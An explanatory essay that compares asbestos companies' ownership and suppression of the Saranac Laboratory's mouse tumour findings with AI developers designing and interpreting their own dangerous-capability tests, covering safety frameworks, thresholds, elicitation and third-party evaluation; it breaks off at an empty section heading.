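# Asbestos Companies' Control of Health Research and AI Developers' Testing of Their Own Models

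## What is being compared?

Starting in the 1930s, American asbestos companies paid for research into whether asbestos caused disease. They owned the results and decided what to publish. Today, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models design, run and interpret most of the tests used to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In both cases, a company with money at stake has a large say in what anyone learns about the hazards of its product.

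### Asbestos and its diseases

Asbestos is a group of natural mineral fibres that are strong and resist heat. Of its six main forms, chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the most common commercial type and the one companies mined in Quebec. Manufacturers wove asbestos into cloth, wrapped it around hot pipes, mixed it into cement for roof tiles and put it in brake linings. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) reports that Americans used more than 700,000 tons a year in the 1960s and 1970s, but only 14,600 tons in 2000. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Asbestos* (2024) that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

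Three diseases account for most deaths from asbestos. One of them, asbestosis, is scarring of the lungs by inhaled fibres, which stiffens them and makes breathing steadily harder. Doctors named it in the 1920s, and a British study of textile workers in 1930 supported the causal link. In 1935 an American study found changes on the chest X-rays of 87% of textile workers with more than 15 years in the industry. So when companies began paying for research, doctors already knew that asbestos dust scarred lungs, but whether it caused cancer was less settled.

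Reports of lung cancer in workers with asbestosis appeared in the United States and Britain in the mid-1930s. Lung cancer has other causes, smoking above all, so a single case is weak evidence that asbestos causes it. Researchers have to compare the number of cases in an exposed group with the number expected in similar unexposed people. Lemen and Landrigan describe a later American study of 632 insulation workers in which 45 died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 6.6.

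Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and asbestos is its main cause. The disease is otherwise so rare that even a few dozen cases can be meaningful evidence. In 1960 researchers described 33 patients, 32 of whom had known exposure to asbestos from a mining region of South Africa. Several had lived near a mine but never worked in one. Asbestos kills 12,000 to 15,000 Americans each year, and Lemen and Landrigan attribute about 60% of these deaths to lung cancer, 15 to 20% to mesothelioma and about 10% to asbestosis. *Chrysotile Asbestos Factsheet* (2025), an Australian government publication, lists all three diseases among the effects of chrysotile, a type of asbestos.

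### Why company records mattered

These diseases have a long latency, the time between first exposure and disease. Between 1953 and 1956, Juanita Rodarmel breathed fibres that her first husband carried home on his clothes from an Illinois factory. In 2009, a jury heard her claim over the resulting mesothelioma (*Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C*, Illinois Appellate Court, 2011).

A short study of asbestos is misleading because the disease takes years to appear. In 1938, the US Public Health Service published a study that compared dust levels with workers' health and proposed a limit of five million particles per cubic foot of air. Most of the workers had been in the trade for less than five years, and only 66 for more than ten. Three workers had asbestosis despite working below the proposed limit. The investigators called the figure tentative, but it remained the recommended level for about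 thirty years. This was a government study, so research can miss a slow disease even when no company controls it.

Because asbestos diseases take decades to appear, employers' records were also unusually valuable. A man who started work at twenty might fall ill at fifty, long after changing jobs, and his doctor would have no obvious reason to connect his case with others. A company that kept employment histories, dust measurements and years of X-rays could compare cases and see a pattern before anyone outside had the means to look for one.

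Decades later, the same files became evidence in lawsuits. Patients who sued had to show what a company knew when they were exposed, and letters and laboratory reports were often the best proof. The jury in the Rodarmel case saw correspondence from 1936. Much of the historical scholarship also depends on documents that companies disclosed only under legal pressure. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*, for example, draws on once-secret corporate documents and on testimony from lawsuits. Lawyers trying to win cases chose much of what was disclosed this way, so the documents should be read alongside the published science of their time.

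### The asbestos organisations

Five organisations recur in this history.

- **Johns-Manville** mined asbestos, used it in its own products and sold the fibre to other manufacturers.
- **Raybestos-Manhattan** was another American manufacturer and, like Johns-Manville, one of nine companies that agreed in 1936 to fund experiments on animals.
- **The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association** was the trade body of the companies that mined chrysotile in that province.
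- **Metropolitan Life** was an insurance company whose physician, Anthony Lanza, later consulted for asbestos companies.
- **The Saranac Laboratory**, in the village of Saranac Lake, New York, was a tuberculosis research centre with chambers for exposing animals to dust. Its director, the pathologist LeRoy Gardner, ran the experiments that the nine companies funded.

How far the companies acted together is in dispute. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concluded that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed information on asbestos and cancer and then suppressed it. In the Illinois case, a jury found that two companies, the successors of two brake manufacturers, had joined a conspiracy to call asbestos safe and hide its dangers. The judges overturned the verdict, partly because they saw no evidence that either firm had agreed to this with anyone by the mid-1950s, though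 they did see evidence that each had done such things on its own initiative. The two conclusions are compatible, since the court ruled on two firms and Lilienfeld wrote about an industry, but the answer depends heavily on whose conduct is at issue and what counts as proof.

### How developers test AI models

The AI side of the comparison covers general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers worry that some of these abilities could also help attackers. For example, a model that can explain laboratory methods to a student might also help someone make a weapon.

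A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which AI abilities require which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework followed that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers with a framework. No law required the first ones, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, names laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on these frameworks.

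A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company sets one. Staff start from a severe harm, trace the main ways a model could cause it, and define the threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned safeguards for such models include automatic filters on dangerous requests and tighter protection against theft.

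That threshold contains no number, so somebody has to judge what "significantly help" means. An inspector with the right instrument could compare the air in a factory with the old dust limit, but setting that limit also involved judgment. In 1956 Herbert Stokinger, a longtime member of the committee that recommended American dust limits, told its parent body that the limits were "nothing but educated guesses".

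A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers turn parts of a feared scenario into tasks and score the results. They might ask the model to solve laboratory problems that a weapon-maker would face, or give it a practice computer network to break into. A high score is fairly direct evidence of ability, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed for lack of a good prompt, the right software tools or enough attempts. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called *elicitation*, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Asbestos research had a similar asymmetry, in that investigators learned a good deal from finding disease in workers after four years but very little from finding none.

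Developers report much of this in a *system card*, a document that the company selling a new model writes and publishes about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), the card for the next version covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the model's resistance to hidden malicious instructions, among many other topics. It also summarizes METR's findings.

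### Four decisions

Four of the choices made in researching a hazard largely determine how much an outsider can learn from the research. A company can make all four itself or let others make some of them.

**Who chooses the question?** A well-run study of lung scarring may not examine cancer at all, and a test of what a model knows about chemistry doesn't measure its skill at breaking into computers. Choosing the question also includes deciding how long to watch and how hard to look, and it happens before there are any results to argue about. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, its agreement with Anthropic covered only the model's ability to do AI research and development.

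**Who runs the study?** The people who run a study choose the animals and the comparison group or, when testing a model, the prompts and tools. Sponsors of asbestos research often had others do this work. Saranac was a separate institution directed by a respected scientist, and METR is likewise independent of the developers whose models it tests. An outside group's name on a study therefore shows only who ran it, and the other three questions still need answers.

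**Who owns the results and may publish them?** In 1936, Saranac agreed that the companies paying for its research would own the findings and would have to approve any manuscript. METR (2026) reports that it worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. METR had far more freedom than Gardner did, though Anthropic could still influence the wording.

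**Who decides what the results mean?** Someone has to judge from test scores or tissue samples whether a product is safe enough to sell. At Google, an internal body decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and according to the company's own framework, such assessments often involve subjective analysis. A company that makes this judgment itself may still reach a decision that is inconvenient for it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the most serious threshold for cyberattack ability. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training, partly for that reason.

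### The question

If a company with a stake in the results controls these decisions, are its findings unreliable? A finding can be unreliable because it is false, because it is true but omits something readers needed to know, or because nobody outside the company can confirm it, even if it is true and complete. Each of these faults takes different evidence to establish and probably needs a different remedy.

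The comparison also depends on whether AI testing resembles asbestos research in the respects that matter. Anyone with a laboratory could buy asbestos and expose animals to it, but an unreleased model is kept on its developer's computers and outsiders can test it only with permission, so the developer has tighter control than the asbestos companies had. Testers can measure many of a model's abilities in days or weeks, whereas asbestos researchers had to wait for mesothelioma to develop. This speed gives outsiders who have access a chance to check a claim before the harm occurs.

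If control over publication once kept a hazard hidden, it could do so again, so the analogy gives a reason to look closely at who holds that control. It cannot prove that any AI developer has concealed or distorted a result. Illinois conspiracy law has a similar limit. According to the Rodarmel opinion, a jury may treat similar behaviour by two companies as circumstantial evidence of an agreement between them, but that behaviour alone is not enough to prove one. Any case against an AI developer would have to rest on the developer's own tests and what it did with them.

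## What did the asbestos companies buy at the Saranac Laboratory, and what did it find?

On 20 November 1936 Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of Johns-Manville, wrote to LeRoy Gardner at Saranac, offering money for asbestos experiments in the laboratory's dust chambers. The two men had already discussed the experiments and had only the funding left to settle. Brown reported that at a meeting the day before, at least eight companies had said they would pay. He expected the work to take about three years and cost $5,000 a year. Nine companies signed a memorandum of agreement on the day he wrote, so equal shares would have been roughly $550 a year each.

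Much of this correspondence survives in the Illinois Appellate Court's opinion in the Rodarmel case. The signatories included Johns-Manville, UNARCO, and brake-lining makers such as American Brakeblok. UNARCO's Illinois factory employed Juanita Rodarmel's first husband in the 1950s.

### The terms

Brown listed five questions that he expected the experiments to answer:

- How much dust does it take to cause asbestosis?
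- Does asbestos scar the lungs of an animal that has had no earlier infection, and can it produce the X-ray changes of advanced human asbestosis in such an animal?
- Does the scarring keep getting worse after exposure stops?
- Does the harm come from the silicon in asbestos or from its fibrous structure?
- Do "asbestos bodies", which are inhaled fibres that the lung has coated with protein and iron, help a doctor to diagnose the disease?

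All five questions concern asbestosis, and none mentions cancer. They were scientifically reasonable, and several would also interest a company facing claims from sick workers. For example, if scarring needed an earlier infection such as tuberculosis, an employer could partly blame the infection. When the Illinois Appellate Court revised its opinion in September 2011, it added that there was evidence that Johns-Manville wanted data that would help it avoid paying workers' compensation, and that Brown hoped for results favourable to the industry that would stand up in court.

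The list does not mention cancer, but this is weak evidence that anyone was avoiding the subject, because the first reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis had appeared only the year before. It is also unclear who came up with the questions, since Brown and Gardner had discussed the project before Brown wrote them down.

The terms on ownership were much clearer. The companies would own the results, approve any manuscript, and decide "whether, to what extent and in what manner" to make the findings public. Gardner accepted by letter three days later. In February 1937 Brown sent all nine companies copies of the letters and the memorandum, so they all had the terms in writing.

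The clauses that the court quoted let the companies publish all, part or none of what Gardner found. Those clauses contain no time limit and no exception for findings that affected workers' safety. They gave the companies no power over how Gardner ran the chambers or read his microscope slides.

It is harder to say how tightly this bound Gardner in practice. Gerrit Schepers, a physician who later directed Saranac, knew the laboratory's files well. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), he wrote that Gardner described his animal results in quarterly reports to sponsors between 1932 and 1946 but lacked permission to publish them. In 1942, however, Gardner published a journal article on chrysotile in animal tissues, so some of his asbestos research reached other scientists.

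### What the experiments showed about asbestosis

Saranac's main method was to make animals breathe asbestos dust. Staff kept them for eight hours a day, six days a week, in a small room where a rotating paddle threw asbestos into the air. They used mostly guinea pigs, with smaller numbers of rabbits, rats, cats, dogs and mice. The air was dustier than in most factories because small animals do not live long enough to develop the disease at ordinary dust levels. At intervals the staff killed a few animals and examined their lungs, while others stayed in the dust for up to three years. The researchers also injected asbestos into animals to see how tissue reacted to direct contact.

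The work took far longer than Brown had planned. In February 1943 Gardner wrote to him that he had analysed most of the results. Preparing slides and testing tissue from more than 800 animals had left him no time to write a full report, so he enclosed an annotated outline of a proposed monograph.

Saranac sent Johns-Manville a finished report in September 1948, two years after Gardner's death, with answers to several of Brown's questions. Long fibres damaged tissue, but short fibres of the same chemical composition did little damage. Fibrous minerals without silicon could produce the same kind of reaction. These results suggested that the structure of the fibres caused the damage. The researchers also concluded that the coating on an asbestos body stopped the fibre inside from doing further damage, and that this limited the disease once exposure ended. Inhaled asbestos did not significantly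 change the course of tuberculosis in deliberately infected animals.

The report's main conclusions did not include a safe concentration of dust, although Brown had asked about that first. The conclusion about progression was the most useful to an employer, since it suggested that a worker with early asbestosis might not get much worse after leaving the job. But guinea pigs live only a few years, so they could not show what happens to human lungs over several decades.

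### The tumours in the mice

The laboratory found its evidence on cancer by accident. Gardner's 1943 outline compared lung tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos with tumours in mice from Saranac's experiments on other dusts.

| Dust | Mice | Time in the dust | Mice with lung tumours, as Gardner gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-fibre asbestos | 11 | 15 to 24 months | 81.8% |
| Short-fibre asbestos | 22 | No more than 12 months | 13.8% |
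| Four other dusts, short exposure | 51 | 10 to 12 months | 1.9% |
| Four other dusts, long exposure | 143 | 23 to 31 months | 18.8% |

Gardner called the results "suggestive but not conclusive" for several reasons. He had unintentionally used a strain of white mice that develops tumours for no apparent reason. Many of the mice in the other dust experiments belonged to different strains. Too few of the asbestos mice had lived beyond 15 months, the time many tumours apparently took to appear. Most importantly, he had no control group of unexposed mice of the same strain and age. Two or three years of asbestos dust also had not increased lung tumours in guinea pigs, rabbits, rats, cats or dogs.

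The outline also contains several arithmetic errors. Gardner wrote that 8 of the 11 long-fibre mice had malignant lung tumours, which is 72.7%, but he gave the rate as 81.8%, which corresponds to 9 of 11. He gave the rate in short-fibre mice as 13.8%, but three tumours among 22 mice is 13.6%. He also put the long-fibre rate at "over 16 times" the average for mice that inhaled other dusts for comparable periods, but 81.8% is only about 4.4 times that average of 18.8%. He was correct that the long-fibre rate was more than three times the highest rate in any other group, which was 25% in mice exposed to flint.

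Gardner's handwritten notes, which Schepers transcribed, record growths of some kind in nine of the 11 mice. Gardner was unsure whether one of the nine had a tumour or the effects of a chronic infection. Leaving that animal out gives eight, which may explain the discrepancy in the count, although Gardner never said so. The notes also list two mice at 12 months, whereas the outline gives 15 to 24 months.

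There is also a dispute about whether the tumours were malignant. Four of the nine mice had adenomas, benign tumours of glandular tissue that are common in mice. One had an unmistakable cancer, a large tumour that had replaced a lobe of the lung and spread to the liver and spleen. Gardner's notes on the other four are uncertain. One growth may have been an infection, two have a question mark after the diagnosis, and the last was a lung tumour of no stated type in an animal whose abdomen was full of other tumours.

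Schepers was replying to Philip Enterline, who in 1993 had questioned whether Gardner's work showed that asbestos caused cancer in mice. As Schepers understood him, Enterline thought Gardner had found only adenomas that arose spontaneously. Schepers argued that most of the tumours were malignant. Gardner's notes don't fit either description well. The cancer that had spread was plainly more than an adenoma, but most of the tumours were malignant only if all four uncertain cases were cancers, and Gardner had tentatively diagnosed one of those as a benign tumour. Gardner was therefore more definite in 1943, when he referred to "malignant tumors" in eight mice, than he was in his notes.

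This matters less for the comparison with other dusts, because Gardner gave their tumour rates for lung tumours in general. The comparable figure for asbestos is therefore also the number of mice with any lung tumour.

None of the mice developed asbestosis. Gardner later suggested that their air passages were too small for fibrous asbestos to enter, but some fibres must have got in, because the 1948 report described numerous asbestos bodies in mice killed late in the experiment. In his outline, Gardner raised the possibility that asbestosis led to tumours. But if asbestos caused the tumours in these mice, it did so without first scarring their lungs.

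### How much can nine tumours in 11 mice show?

Suppose that asbestos has no effect on tumours. Each mouse then has whatever chance of a tumour is normal for its strain at that age. Call this chance *p*. If the mice are independent of one another, the probability that at least nine out of 11 develop tumours is:

55*p*⁹(1 − *p*)² + 11*p*¹⁰(1 − *p*) + *p*¹¹

The three terms are the chances of exactly nine, ten and 11 tumours, and 55 is the number of ways to pick the two mice that stay healthy.

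The answer depends on *p*. The average for Saranac's other long dust experiments was 18.8%. But Murphy, a cancer researcher who reviewed Gardner's results for the National Cancer Institute, said some of his laboratory's strains normally had rates of 50 to 80%.

| Normal tumour rate in the strain | Chance of at least 9 in 11 | Chance of at least 8 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | About 1 in 90,000 | About 1 in 6,700 |
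| 50% | About 3% | About 11% |
| 80% | About 62% | About 84% |

If Gardner's mice normally had tumours at the 18.8% rate, chance is a very poor explanation for his result. He had looked at many groups of animals, which made it more likely that one would stand out by luck, but even with a hundred such groups, the probability of a result this extreme in at least one would be only about 1 in 900. Age doesn't explain the result either, because the comparison mice had spent longer in the dust and so had more time to grow tumours.

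If the normal rate were 80%, however, nine tumours in 11 mice would be an ordinary result. The conclusion depends on the strain's normal rate, which Gardner didn't know, though he thought the asbestos mice were unusually susceptible. Mice from the same litter may also resemble one another, in which case 11 animals provide less information than the formula assumes.

The short-fibre mice are the closest we have to evidence of the strain's tumour rate. Gardner wrote that he had used the tumour-prone strain in three asbestos inhalation experiments, and the short-fibre experiment may have been one of them. If it was, only 3 of 22 mice from the strain had tumours after up to a year in dust. That makes a very high rate in young mice unlikely but leaves the rate unknown for the second year, when Gardner expected most tumours to appear. The short-fibre result is also weak evidence of harm. Of the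 51 mice briefly exposed to other dusts, one (1.9%) had a tumour. If the type of dust made no difference, at least three of the four tumours would still fall among the 22 asbestos mice by chance about 8% of the time.

Keeping a few dozen mice of the same strain in clean air for two years would have done much to settle the question.

According to Reeves and colleagues, Nordmann and Sorge were the first to produce lung tumours experimentally with asbestos, in 1941, also using mice and chrysotile. Reeves and colleagues describe the result as an increase in the animals' natural tendency to develop adenomas, so it shares one of the weaknesses of Gardner's. German officials took the human evidence more seriously than Gardner did. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Germany made lung cancer a compensable disease in 1943 for workers with any degree of asbestosis.

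The Illinois judges inferred from Gardner's letters and a witness's testimony that by 1948 nobody had published a report of asbestos causing cancer in laboratory animals. They do not seem to have known about the German mice, although counting those adenomas as cancer is open to the same objection as Gardner's results.

The healthy lungs of Saranac's other species were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Guinea pigs and rabbits seem to be poor subjects for research on asbestos cancers, since later experiments produced only benign tumours in them. Rats are more useful, and *The Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos in Rats* found that its results matched those in humans in several respects. But Saranac's rats had shown no increase in lung tumours, so a negative result could depend on the details of the experiment as well as on the choice of animal.

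### The application to the National Cancer Institute

In his February 1943 letter to Brown, Gardner said the question of cancer now seemed more significant than he had imagined. He wanted to repeat the mouse experiment properly and thought he could find a cancer research funder to pay for it. Because that would take two or three years, he advised leaving cancer out of the current report. Brown cited this advice in 1948, when the companies insisted on deleting the cancer passages.

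Nineteen days after writing to Brown, Gardner applied to the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency. He wrote that the tumours had startled him. He would normally have thought little of them with so few animals, but the medical literature by then contained ten reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis. He had previously attributed those reports to selection, since doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than an ordinary one. He also disclosed the tumour rate in his mice, so the finding reached a government body even though the companies owned the results. It is unclear from the letters whether he asked the companies first.

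The sponsors had by then spent $30,000 over seven years, twice the original budget, and Gardner did not feel he could ask them for more, so he asked the institute for $10,000 to cover two years.

His design addressed the faults of the first experiment. He would breed a large number of cancer-prone mice and split every litter three ways, so that all three groups would have the same ancestry and ages. One group would breathe normal air, one quartz dust and one asbestos dust, for 15 to 24 months, with about 500 mice in each group. The quartz group would show whether any excess of tumours came from asbestos in particular or from breathing mineral dust in general.

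(Schepers later wrote that Gardner had wanted to use mice resistant to cancer. The application specified susceptible ones.)

A trial of this size could have detected a modest effect. Even in a strain where half the unexposed mice develop tumours, a difference of more than about six percentage points between two groups of 500 would be unlikely to occur by chance. Early deaths would have reduced the numbers, but far more than 11 animals would still have been left to compare.

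The institute's Committee on Cooperation in Cancer Research discussed the application in January 1944. Its members deferred to Murphy, whose laboratory they considered the most experienced in lung cancer in mice. He said that Gardner's figure had no significance unless one knew the strain and that its normal rate was low. Another member said that 11 mice were not very impressive, and Murphy agreed that the result meant nothing.

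The other objections varied in quality. Murphy thought it risky to run the project at an institution with no experience in planning cancer experiments. He also thought $10,000 was far too much, because tumours are so easy to induce in a susceptible strain that a trivial sum would probably settle the question. One member doubted that results in inbred mice would apply to humans. Another said, from his experience with patients, that asbestos must be a very small factor in lung cancer. Murphy added that employers should protect workers from the dust anyway, since it was known to scar lungs and might occasionally cause cancer, and he doubted the information would be of great value. The committee voted to refuse the grant.

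Most of this was fair criticism of the original experiment, and Gardner had already conceded in his application that the results so far meant nothing. It was a much weaker reason to reject the new trial, which was designed to supply the missing controls. In the discussion that the Illinois Appellate Court reproduced, nobody mentions the plan to split the litters. Murphy had also misread part of the application, and until a colleague corrected him he thought the 143 mice exposed to other dusts had been exposed to asbestos. His concern about Saranac's inexperience was a better argument, since the laboratory had accidentally used a tumour-prone strain.

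Nothing in that discussion suggests that the asbestos companies influenced the decision. An independent government committee looked at a possible sign of cancer and chose not to pay for a better test, so the sponsors were not the only obstacle to finding out. But the companies could have paid for the test themselves. Split among the nine of them, the $10,000 came to about $1,100 each, and Brown had known since February 1943 that Gardner thought the question important. Schepers believed the mention of cancer frightened the companies into withdrawing, but he didn't witness it, as he first came to Saranac in 1949.

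Saranac eventually ran a controlled experiment. In the early 1950s, according to Schepers, the laboratory exposed 179 mice to chrysotile for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association and kept another 181 unexposed. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had lung tumours, compared with 5.5% of the controls. That is about 17 mice against 10, and a difference that large would occur by chance roughly 15% of the time. Schepers reported that by the end of the experiment the tumour rate in the exposed mice was 5.7 times that in the controls, which would be much stronger evidence, but he did not give the final numbers of animals. He wrote that no publication followed.

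### Gardner's request for the X-rays

Gardner did not live to see that experiment. In April 1946 he wrote to J. P. Woodard of Johns-Manville, who had lent him a paper on cancer and occupation. The number of published cases of lung cancer with asbestosis had risen to 23. Gardner still suspected that selective reporting explained them, because everybody was looking for a cause of cancer and a doctor who found a suspicious job in a patient's history was likely to publish the case. He was inclined to think the link was mistaken, since he knew of no excess of lung cancer in the chest X-rays of the industry's workers. But he found the number of cases impressive, and he reminded Woodard of the tumours in the mice and the missing controls.

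Gardner's X-ray evidence had a serious gap, because films of current employees miss anyone who fell ill after leaving the job. Schepers reported finding a file at Saranac in 1949 with nine lung cancers and two mesotheliomas from Quebec asbestos workers. The mining association's lawyer told Schepers that he had carried the material to Gardner in confidence between 1944 and 1946 and was collecting cases among men who had left their jobs. If that account is right, Gardner may have had some of these cases when he wrote to Woodard, and his statement about current employees could still have been true.

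Gardner proposed to collect better evidence by reviewing all of Johns-Manville's X-rays of its employees. He thought somebody outside the industry should do this for all American asbestos companies, because an outsider's findings would carry more weight. He had in mind the Saranac Laboratory, although asbestos companies had been paying it for years. He told Woodard he hoped to have the opportunity before he died. He died that October, and the court record contains no reply from Johns-Manville.

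## Why were the cancer findings deleted, and was there a scientific reason?

On 30 September 1948, the Saranac Laboratory sent Johns-Manville a 42-page typescript report that included the mouse tumours. When the laboratory published the work in a medical journal in January 1951, it left the tumours out because the companies that had paid for the experiments insisted. The companies gave scientific reasons for the deletion, and some were good.

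### From typescript to article

The laboratory's staff mentioned the tumours in two places. In the part on inhalation experiments, they wrote that 11 of 20 mice had lived at least a year in the dust without much lung infection. Nine of those 11 had tumours, which the staff called "the striking feature of the experiment" and described as usually benign.

The other place was paragraph 92, headed "Neoplasm", a medical word for a tumour. Philip Pratt, a pathologist at Saranac, later testified that he wrote it. He explained that nobody had designed an experiment to look for cancer, and that Gardner had contradicted himself by reporting lung cancers in his 1943 outline but calling the same growths adenomas in his experimental notes. Staff were re-examining the tissue and wanted the opinion of the new director, Vorwald, who was in Europe. Pratt promised a supplement, but the judges in the Rodarmel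 case found no sign that anyone ever wrote one, as they said in their revised opinion, published by the Illinois Courts.

Vandiver Brown sent the typescript to the other sponsors in October and asked them not to show it to anyone outside their companies. He thought publication would be good for the industry "provided some of the speculative comments are omitted". He invited the sponsors to lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November to agree on changes before anyone spoke to Saranac.

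Two of the companies replied in writing before the lunch. Keasbey & Mattison Company told Brown in a letter dated 28 October, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), that the results on tumours and pneumonia were inconclusive and that all of paragraph 92 should be deleted. It also reminded him that the report belonged to the companies. It considered other findings most significant, such as the one that only long fibres seemed to do harm.

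American Brakeblok was much less worried. Its physician, Hamlin, saw no cause for undue concern in the report because similar reports were common in the medical literature. He suggested only that Saranac might soften a hint that asbestos had contributed to pneumonia in the animals. The Illinois judges at first thought that by "similar reports" Hamlin meant reports about pneumonia. In their revised opinion, they noted that an expert witness for American Brakeblok's successor had conceded that Hamlin meant the 80 to 90 publications on asbestos and cancer that existed by 1948. Hamlin couldn't attend the lunch, so his company asked Brown to act for it.

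On 12 November Brown wrote to American Brakeblok that the sponsors had unanimously decided to delete the references to cancer and tumours, and that they would insist on it. He gave four reasons:

1. The experiments had not aimed to measure how often asbestos caused cancer.
2. Gardner had thought that cancer needed a separate study of two to three years.
3. Gardner had advised leaving cancer out of the report.
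4. Gardner had accidentally used a strain of mice that develops tumours for no apparent reason.

By then Brown had collected every copy of the draft except Hamlin's, which Hamlin wanted to keep. Brown asked the company to get it back. He wrote that everyone at the lunch felt it would be "most unwise" to leave drafts in circulation if the final version was substantially different. The company agreed to ask Hamlin for his copy.

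Some popular accounts, including the podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, put this meeting in January 1947. The typescript did not exist then, and the decision the podcast quotes is in Brown's letter of 12 November 1948.

It was also unclear at first which document the companies had cut. Brown called it "Asbestos Pneumoconiosis", but the copy in the court record has a different title, and in their first opinion the judges treated Brown's document as a separate report that had since disappeared. The letter from Keasbey & Mattison Company indicates that there was only one document, because its writer used Brown's title for a report dated 30 September 1948 and correctly gave the number and heading of the cancer paragraph. The judges accepted this in their revised opinion. The surviving typescript is therefore the text that the sponsors discussed.

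The article named Vorwald, Pratt and a colleague, Thomas Durkan, as its authors. The Illinois Appellate Court compared it with the typescript and found that paragraph 92 and every mention of tumours in the mice had been removed, while the rest seemed identical. Yet a footnote on the first page described the article as "a complete survey of the entire experimental investigation". Leaving out a doubtful result can be reasonable, but calling the article complete was misleading because readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

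### Were Brown's reasons good ones?

All four of Brown's statements were accurate. The one about the strain of mice was the most serious, given the missing controls. The National Cancer Institute's reviewers had refused Gardner a grant partly for that reason. If the laboratory had proposed to announce that asbestos caused cancer in mice, the sponsors would have been right to object.

But Pratt had already said in his paragraph that the experiment was not designed to study cancer and that the tumours might be benign. The sponsors could have asked him to add that the strain was prone to tumours and that there were no controls. They did almost the same with the pneumonia finding, which Brown wrote they would not ask to have deleted, only to have more emphasis put on the reasons to doubt that dust was the cause. None of the surviving letters explains why a caveat was enough for pneumonia but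 not for tumours.

Being inconclusive was evidently not enough to get a passage cut. The sponsors did not object to the typescript's theory that asbestos scars the lung by mechanical irritation, which the staff described only as seeming "more likely". The two cases aren't equal, though, because this theory had better experimental support than the tumour findings did.

Brown's second and third reasons both relied on advice Gardner gave in February 1943, when he still hoped to get money for a proper study. By the time of the lunch, almost five years after the grant was refused, the study had not begun. The sponsors used Gardner's advice to wait for better evidence as a reason to publish none.

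Gardner may also have changed his mind. In 1946 he reminded Johns-Manville of the tumours, though he didn't ask to publish them. Schepers implies that the manuscript Gardner left at his death included the mouse cancers, but this is uncertain because Pratt cited only the 1943 outline and the experimental notes.

At least one qualified contemporary thought the work could be published with the tumour findings included. Kenneth Lynch was a pathologist who in 1935 had co-written one of the first American reports of lung cancer with asbestosis. In 1947 he told Metropolitan Life that he had read Gardner's outline and found it "valuable and publishable as it stands". A dissenting judge quoted his letter in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Jones v. Pneumo Abex LLC* (2019). The outline included the tumour figures and Gardner's own list of their faults, though Lynch was commenting on the whole outline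 and not endorsing the mouse result in particular.

Pratt disagreed, testifying in a 1996 deposition that omitting cancer from the article had been scientifically correct. His testimony is important because he had examined the mouse slides himself in the 1940s, but nobody asked him what he had seen in them or what had become of the supplement. He was also one of the article's authors, and American Brakeblok's successor company had retained him as an expert. He testified that he had not taken part in the editing and knew of no pressure from the sponsors, so he could say little about why they wanted the cuts.

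### What readers missed

By 1951 doctors had other reasons to suspect that asbestos caused lung cancer. The lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention* gives figures that Merewether, a British factory inspector, published in 1949. Lung cancer was found in 31 of 235 autopsies on people with asbestosis (13.2%), but in only 91 of 6,884 on people with silicosis, the lung scarring caused by silica dust (1.3%). This comparison partly addressed Gardner's worry that doctors published only striking cases, because both groups came from autopsies on people with a dust disease.

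American doctors could also read about the German mouse experiment. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949) reported that a fifth of the surviving mice had developed squamous cell cancer, which starts in the lining of the airways. The paper took this as evidence of a specific cause, because mice spontaneously develop a different type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma. This was a much bolder reading than that of Reeves and colleagues, who described only an increase in adenomas.

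So the sponsors withheld a possible second animal result, produced by a laboratory the industry itself had chosen, but they did not keep the idea of asbestos cancer from the medical profession. Barry Castleman, an expert witness for the Rodarmels, testified that publishing the result would have "gone a long way" towards getting asbestos accepted as a cause of cancer. The judges pointed out that he had no apparent training in pathology and had stressed the need for controls. Hamlin wrote in 1948 that he expected no unfavourable reaction to the report.

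Castleman probably overestimated what 11 mice without controls could have proved, but publication could have prompted someone else to repeat the experiment. Murphy, who reviewed Gardner's grant application, thought the question would be cheap to settle. Any cancer laboratory could have tried to settle it, but only if its staff had known about the tumours.

The gap in the record was still there in 1988, when the epidemiologist Philip Enterline wrote that most early animal studies of asbestos had been considered negative for cancer and that the first positive one was reported in 1967. The Saranac deletion can only partly explain the gap, because the German experiment had been in print since 1941.

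### Were the tumours cancers?

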